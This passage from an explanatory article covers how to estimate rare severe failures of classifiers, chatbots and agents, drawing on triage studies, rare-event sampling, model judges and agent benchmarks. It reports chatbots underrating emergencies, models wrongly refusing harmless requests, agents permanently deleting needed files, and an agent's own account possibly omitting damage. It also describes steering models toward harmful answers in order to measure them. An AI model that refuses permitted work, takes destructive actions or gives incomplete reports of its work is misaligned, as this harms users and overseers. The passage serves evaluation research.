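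Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it estimates the probability as zero if the search finds no input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Activation extrapolation could in principle handle such cases because it doesn't need to find a failure, but it assumes the two parts of the activation are independent, which may not be true.

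### Choosing between estimates that are too high and too low

Errors in the estimates have unequal costs too, since underestimating a failure rate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while overestimating it may only delay a safe one. Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a measure called Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = (true rate / estimate) − ln(true rate / estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.70, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.40. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have for a real model.

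Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable asymmetry, α. For a true rate r and an estimate e, it is the integral from r to e of

(t − r) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. They then multiply by a power of r so that a tenfold error counts about equally for common and rare events. At α = 1.5 the loss treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and at α = 2 it is almost the same as Itakura–Saito loss. The choice can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented estimators (ignoring ε):

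| Estimator | Average loss at α = 1.5 | Average loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact for half of the events, ten times too low for the rest | 1.48 | 3.35 |
| Always ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |

The same reversal happened on Wu and Hilton's test. Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to a model's activations. At α = 1.5, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation extrapolation performed best because it tends to overestimate, and the loss penalises overestimates only lightly.

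An evaluator should therefore choose α before comparing methods, for the same reason NIST fixes its error costs in advance. A large α suits a safety audit, but it can also reward a method that consistently errs toward caution. Using the least biased method and adding an explicit safety margin would be more informative.

The reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu warn that their method may find activations that no real text would produce, and they don't present its estimates as safety guarantees.

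### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

Another approach uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to the probability that a given prompt produces an unwanted output. A few prompts usually account for much of the risk, so they studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

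The method takes logarithms twice of the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fits a straight line to the results, and extends the line to a larger number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. Using ten times as many prompts has multiplied the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. If the pattern holds, the exponent will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50.

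The main experiments used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked four Claude models, now long out of date, about 19 dangerous substances, and each result was the probability of one specific sentence in reply. This differs from the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same information in many other words.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but it would be a weak basis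 for deciding whether to release a system.

The results were better in a more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This experiment was smaller and left out substances for which an early prompt had succeeded at least half the time.

Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They point out that real attackers would adapt their prompts to the model. A mushroom evaluator could try the same method on the probability a model assigns to "edible" for each death cap photograph, but the photographs would need to resemble the ones users take.

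### Rare events in whole responses

For longer outputs, researchers usually fix the prompt and study the randomness in the model's answers. Dorman and colleagues did this with TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and a single prompt about a rhinoceros. They looked for stories that were unusually hard to read and stories with unusually high or low probability.

Dorman and colleagues' program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change with a bias towards extreme stories. They ran it with several strengths of bias and combined the results to calculate the natural probabilities. Using the same number of generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method estimated the probabilities of events orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could detect. It also produced examples of the failures.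 Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of this nonsense a high probability. The estimates for the rarest events hadn't fully settled, and some changed by nearly their full value when the researchers doubled the length of the run, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on five larger open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each one, they created an unsafe version by shifting its internal activations and sampled that version's answers to 313 harmful requests. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Their estimates of how often an automatic judge would rate the original model's answers as harmful matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found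 that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted a method from molecular simulation called weighted ensemble sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. In an example with 100 half-written answers, each starts with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, the program sorts 95 into a harmless-looking group and five into a worrying one. It copies or drops answers until each group has 50, divides each group's total weight equally among them, and continues all 100. Each harmless-looking answer now has a weight of 0.019 and each worrying one 0.001. If three worrying answers and no others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.3%.

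Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any finite number of samples, however the program forms the groups. But poor groups make individual estimates very unreliable, as their results for one story prompt show. Each method had 14,336 samples per run, and the event was a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000:

| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Spread between runs | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
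|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best groups tested | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, groups based only on toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |

The best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while ideal splitting would in theory be 440 times as efficient for an event of similar rarity. The best version's estimates still had a spread larger than the probability itself, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The version that used only the toxicity score was less efficient than plain sampling.

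Liu and colleagues also tried the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt. Its spread was 3.72, which implies an efficiency of about 0.6, worse than plain sampling. The test covered only one prompt on a small model and was run by the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that a 10- to 20-fold efficiency gain on one task may not carry over to another. The average estimates are too noisy to rank the methods, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories.

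In another experiment, Liu and colleagues showed what happens when a test distribution misses some failures. They set the methods up to look for very toxic stories, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of a broader category that included milder ones. The true probability was about 29 in 100,000. The two importance-sampling methods estimated 11 and 12 in 100,000 because their samples were concentrated on very toxic stories, while the weighted ensemble estimates ranged from 28.5 to 33. Weighted ensembles therefore have an advantage if an evaluator might later count more kinds of answer as severe.

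### Which methods work without access to the model's internals?

Outside evaluators often can't see a commercial model's activations or token probabilities. Angell and colleagues' method needs both, and the best versions of weighted ensemble sampling need the activations. Dorman and colleagues' method needs only the completions, but the evaluator must be able to restart an answer partway through.

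Eshra and colleagues designed a form of multilevel splitting that needs only a model's replies, and they tested it on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their program draws random numbers, uses a smaller model to convert them into a string of tokens, and sends the string as a prompt. It then gradually changes the numbers to produce longer or more repetitive replies. They report estimates from as few as 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, even ideal splitting would estimate a probability of 1% with a relative error of about 42%, compared with about 70% for plain sampling.

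Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, which is not how real users write them. They say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use. The probabilities also varied a lot with the smaller model used to generate the prompts, so even a comparison between two models depends on that choice.

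### When the judge makes more errors than the model

A computer can count tokens or repeated phrases without error, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgement. Researchers usually give this job to another model, because people can't read millions of answers. That model's error rate limits how rare a failure the test can measure.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, it will flag the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers will then be about 100 times the true rate, and a better sampling method would make that estimate more precise without correcting the judge's error.

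Even rare errors by the judge could have inflated one of Angell and colleagues' results. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of the 313 requests, the judge rated the answer as harmful for 1.6% of them. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, the judge rated at least one answer as harmful for 74% of them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The model may well have given harmful answers to most of the 74%, but showing this would require checking the flagged answers or knowing the judge's error rate very precisely.

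Subtracting the judge's expected errors doesn't work well for very rare failures. In the example with ten harmful answers in a million, estimating the true rate to within 10% would require knowing the false-flag rate to within one in a million. People would have to check about a billion harmless answers to measure it that precisely.

As with mislabelled photographs, people can recheck the roughly 1,010 flagged answers and a sample of the others, which is much easier than rechecking them all. With importance sampling or splitting, they should review the flagged answers before the evaluator calculates the estimate, because a program that searches for high scores will also find answers that the judge scores high by mistake. The evaluator then leaves each rejected answer and its weight out of the sum.

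## How can language models and agents be tested for rare severe errors?

A confusion pair requires a fixed list of possible answers, which chatbots and agents don't have. Evaluators can instead pair a situation with a harmful response, such as advising someone to wait in an emergency, or deleting the only copy of a file when asked to tidy a folder. The situation replaces the true class, and the confusion rate is the share of test cases with that situation in which the system responds in the harmful way.

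The hard part is deciding which responses count as harmful. When a classifier outputs "grisette", that plainly means the mushroom is edible, but a chatbot's advice can be conditional. It might tell a patient to see a doctor today, or to go to the emergency department immediately if a home test reads high. The evaluator's rule determines whether this counts as advice to wait. Recent studies of medical triage (deciding how soon someone needs care) show how much the rule can matter.

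### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. The first independent safety study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), tested it that month with 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether someone played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. It chose too low a level in 51.6% of emergencies.

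That figure covers only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers also tested four emergencies with more obvious symptoms:

| Emergency | Missed, with test results | Missed, without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

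Across all six illnesses, the tool missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 51.6% estimates how often it fails real users, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. The 16 versions of a case are also closely related, so they are not 16 independent tests. The asthma result is still worrying. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool noticed early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma case but still advised waiting.

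The tool also made the opposite error, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of the answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 basic cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied whether the case kept its clinical wording or sounded like a patient, and whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely:

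| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all cases | Asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Across formats, accuracy varied by less than six percentage points but the rate of the dangerous error tripled, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the format hardly mattered.

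But the free-text answers may not have been more dangerous. Every answer graded as not urgent enough still recommended care within a day or two. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The graders, also language models, had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of the disputed answers considered both safe.

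A fairer test would track what happens after the advice is given. The evaluator could write the patient's replies in advance, including whether the patient owns a glucose meter and what it reads, and score where the patient ends up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend such scripted replies and call the lack of such a test the most important gap in this research, including their own work.

### Do newer chatbots miss fewer emergencies?

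The largest comparison of chatbots on emergencies, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), used 112 psychiatric cases written with the help of a language model, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one, and rated their confidence as high.

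The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, largely because all 15 chatbots were tested on the same 28 emergency cases. Adding cases would narrow the interval far more than testing more chatbots.

Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots chose the right level for only about a fifth of the patients who needed an assessment within a week. Accuracy therefore mostly measured false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but recognised 3.6 points fewer emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 5.4 points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 but recognised 7.1 points more emergencies. Each version was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these differences in recognition amount to one case and two cases, too few to show which version is safer. The Gemini comparison does show that a large gain in accuracy can come entirely from fewer false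 alarms.

Human triage also leans towards caution. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits, in which nurses and other staff assigned the wrong triage level in 32.2% of visits but too low a level in only 3.3%. That 3.3% is a share of all visits, while the chatbots' 5.5% is a share of emergencies, so the figures don't show that people are safer than the chatbots.

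Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the most recent models in these triage studies. None of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra, which asked for more evidence whenever its mushroom guess was wrong.

### When the right answer is a question

Patients seldom describe everything relevant in their first message, so a chatbot often needs to ask questions before giving advice. Asking is a form of abstention, and evaluators can include it among the possible answers. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses four answers: ask for more information, recommend home care, recommend seeing a clinician, or recommend urgent care. The right answer can change as the patient reveals more. If someone says only "I feel dizzy", the chatbot should ask for more information, but if they add that one side of their body is weak, they need an ambulance.

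Eleven models wrote ordinary replies at 269 points in such conversations, and GPT-5.5 sorted the replies into the four actions. Even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked for information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have. They usually recommended some kind of care too early. Recommending care early does little harm in an emergency, but early reassurance could stop a patient from mentioning the symptom that matters. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the cases, so errors in how it judges triage could affect both the cases and the scores.

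*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Kanhere and Narasimhan, 2026) found a much larger gap between models and people. Six models rated urgency at five points during conversations between nurses and patients. The best model reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.295 against the reference labels, while three clinicians reached 0.887 to 0.929. The models picked out relevant details from later messages but didn't use them properly, and they tended to choose the middle levels. Favouring the middle levels underrates the most urgent patients and overrates the mildest, and the kappa penalises both errors equally.

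Zhu and colleagues tested the skills separately, using conversations based on 4,041 real emergency visits. GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most information from simulated patients, Claude Fable 5 best predicted the urgency level staff had recorded, and GPT-5.6 gave the most complete and best-supported explanations. A good score on completed records therefore doesn't show that a model will ask the question that reveals an emergency. The recorded levels are also an imperfect answer key because staff often choose the wrong one.

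### Scoring the severity of advice and translations

Most medical advice contains several recommendations, and it can cause harm through what it includes or what it leaves out. For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues had doctors rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases. Leaving out an action rated 9 causes severe harm, as does including one rated 1. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mean mild harm. The main score weights mild, moderate and severe harm in the ratio 1:8:24.

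Suppose a patient needs one action rated 9, two rated 8 and five rated 7, with a total weight of 45. The action rated 9 has a weight of 24, more than the other seven combined, so advice that includes only that action covers 53% of the total, while advice that omits only that action covers 47%. The penalty for omitting it is much stronger than the one in CRIMSON, the score for X-ray reports.

Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. The number 24 therefore doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital that considers it 500 times as bad should look at the rate of severe errors instead.

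For 95.5% of the clearly good or bad actions, all three doctors' ratings fell within a three-point range, which is good agreement by the usual standard. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet that standard but carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. To avoid exaggerating, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors did. An omission that two of the three considered severe therefore counted as moderate, which makes the published rates of severe harm lower than a majority rule would. Their automatic grader pushed the rates up, because it often counted an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it.

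Machine translation has used severity weights for longer. Under a widely used scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, reviewers mark each error and label it minor, major or critical, commonly with penalties of 1, 5 and 25. Consider two translations of a medicine leaflet:

- one has 30 clumsy phrases, for a penalty of 30
- the other has a single error, a dose of 10 mg instead of 1 mg, for a penalty of 25

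The leaflet with the tenfold overdose gets the better score, so the scheme allows evaluators to fail any translation that has a critical error, whatever its score.

Such a rule depends heavily on reviewers agreeing about what is critical. If one reviewer calls an error major and another calls it critical, the penalty changes by 20 points, the same as 20 minor errors. Arle Lommel and colleagues found in 2014 that even trained reviewers often disagreed about which words an error covered and what type it was. Evaluators can reduce the disagreement by defining critical errors by their consequences, with examples such as a wrong dose, a missing "not" in a safety warning or a wrong allergy, and by having several people review each suspected case. For publication, one reviewer rating an error critical should be enough to trigger that review.

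### The worst of several answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single good answer is weak evidence that it is safe. Worst-of-k scoring asks each question k times and keeps the lowest score. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of a severe failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With 100 answers it is about 63%.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, includes a worst-case score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 doctors helped to develop the test and that worst-case scores for models from early 2025 were about a third lower than average scores. A HealthBench score can be low because an answer left out something useful, so the drop doesn't measure harm directly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a substantial average improvement across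 a combination of health tests from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, which was released in May 2026. This average doesn't show whether the worst answers improved.

The 9.6% figure is calculated as if every question carried the same risk. Two hypothetical models could both fail in 1% of answers but distribute those failures differently. Model P has a 1% chance of failing on any question, while Model Q always fails on one question in 100 and never on the rest. Model P fails on 9.6% of questions under worst-of-10 scoring, and Model Q fails on 1%. Model Q may still be more dangerous for someone who asks a question it always fails, because asking again will never reveal the mistake.

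Real models are often closer to Model Q. *CARM* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 70% accuracy on contest math problems. If it had a 70% chance on every problem, it would answer correctly in all 16 of 16 attempts on less than 1% of them. The estimated share was about 44%, so the model was nearly always right on some problems and often wrong on others. Evaluators should therefore publish the failure rate for each question along with the worst-of-k score, and on a fixed budget they will usually learn more by adding new questions than by repeating old ones.

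The same distinction determines whether voting helps. Taking the majority of three answers lowers Model P's failure rate from 1% to about 0.03% but leaves Model Q's at 1%. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on cases where a clinician's mistaken reasoning included harmful next steps, and counted how often the models repeated them. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most of a model's answers reduced the harm at every level of severity. For ten of the models, it would have removed every step in the most serious category, those that could cause death. The other 11 consistently repeated at least one of those steps, so voting would not have removed it.

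### Should an agent's destructive actions count separately?

An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a folder, moving files and sending a message, and each action adds some risk. If every action had an independent 0.1% chance of destroying something important, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once.

Many evaluations measure only whether the agent finished the task. τ-bench, a customer service simulation that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, adds a stricter score called pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. GPT-4o, now long out of date, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass only about 43% of tasks at k =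 8.

Pass^k measures reliability, but it doesn't separate harmless failures from destructive ones. An agent that gives up and says so fails the attempt in the same way as one that wipes a customer's records. Suppose two agents each tidy 1,000 folders:

| | Agent R | Agent S |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied the folder as asked | 950 | 900 |
| Permanently deleted a needed file | 8 | 1 |
| Stopped or asked for help | 42 | 99 |

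Agent R scores higher on completion and pass^k. Agent S is the better choice if losing a file is more than about eight times as bad as leaving a task unfinished, because it avoids seven file losses but interrupts 57 more tasks. Most people would accept the extra interruptions to protect their only copy of a thesis, but they might not for files with a backup.

Some developers and researchers have begun to score whether an agent avoids harm separately from whether it completes its task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, includes a test of whether the model avoids destroying a user's data. Ido Levy and colleagues' ST-WebAgentBench, first published in 2024, counts a web task as complete only if the agent also obeyed every policy, such as asking for consent before a deletion. This rule reduced the number of tasks counted as complete by more than a third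 for the three agents tested. However, the combined score doesn't show whether an agent skipped a confirmation or erased an account.

A test of destructive actions should compare the state of the whole system before and after each run, including files unrelated to the task. The agent's own account isn't enough, since it may omit damage the agent didn't detect. The evaluator should list in advance which changes are allowed and which can be undone. The test also needs tasks that require deleting something, or an agent that refuses to delete anything will get a perfect score.

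By the rule of three, about 3,000 varied runs without a destructive action would put the rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, an agent that does 20 tasks a day would still destroy something about once every 50 days. Running the agent on copies of the files, or keeping backups outside its reach, could reduce the harm with much less effort than it would take to prove a lower rate.

### Wrongful help and wrongful refusal

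A model that helps with a dangerous request makes one kind of error, and a model that refuses a harmless request makes the other. Evaluators can treat them like the two errors of a fraud detector. Here are two invented models that each receive a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests it helped with | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless requests it refused | 1,000 | 20,000 |

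Model U prevents three more cases of dangerous help but refuses 19,000 more requests. It is the better model only if one case of dangerous help is at least about 6,300 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Dangerous help is clearly that bad when it could lead to many deaths, but probably not when the answer is in any library book. A single ratio for all dangerous requests therefore makes little sense, and the evaluator should group requests by the harm that the help would add.

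XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, tests for overcaution. It contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. The safe requests are deliberately hard cases, so a model's refusal rate on them doesn't show how often it wrongly refuses requests in ordinary use.

Refusing to answer can also be the more harmful error. If a parent asks how much of a medicine is poisonous because a child has just swallowed some, the child could die if the model refuses to help. The best reply might be to give the poison centre's number and urge the parent to call at once, without discussing doses in detail. Scoring replies only as "helped" or "refused" would miss this option, just as scoring only the species name missed the warnings in Quesma's mushroom test.

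### How far do the classifier methods carry over?

Expected loss, ceilings, confidence bounds and rare-event sampling also work for language models and agents, once somebody has decided which responses count as severe failures. That decision is less reliable than it was for mushrooms, where an expert could identify the species.

Language models now do much of this grading, and their accuracy depends on what the evaluator asks them to judge. Wu and colleagues' grader checked advice against a list of actions that doctors had rated. It agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78). Weilnhammer and colleagues used a model to identify how soon a reply recommended an assessment. It matched two human coders 82% of the time, about as often as the coders matched each other.

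Model graders do much worse on broader questions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) asked models whether medical answers left out something critical. Their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' absolute scores showed almost no agreement. These results suggest having experts list beforehand what would be dangerous to omit in each case, then asking the grader only whether the answer includes it.

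The grader should be a different model from the one under test. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), four models each judged their own mental-health conversations more leniently than the other judges did. The study found no general leniency towards other models from the same developer.

Lists written in advance have gaps. Wu and colleagues built theirs by having doctors merge and check 17,278 suggestions from eight language models. The score for harmful recommendations counts only those that match the list, so a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models had suggested would not lower the score. Evaluators should therefore read a random sample of the unmatched recommendations and add any new dangers to the list before the next round.

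Broad categories catch more of the unexpected failures, but sorting failures into them is error-prone. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 reported incidents, mostly security flaws, into 20 categories. About 93% of the labels were right for the clearest categories. Only 13% were right for attacks on the databases that some AI systems search, mainly because the models confused these attacks with similar categories, so a count based on those labels would have been almost meaningless.

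The largest difference from classifiers is that the harm from a language model's answer depends on what people do with it. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write treatment plans for some of the NOHARM cases, with and without AI. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors often left out the AI's good recommendations. Adding everything the AI suggested to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the AI achieved. The AI's own score therefore overstated how much of its good advice would reach patients. The study didn't measure how often doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation, which a hospital would need to know before relying on them as a safeguard. The hospital could measure this by planting known errors in simulated advice and counting how many end up in the final plans.
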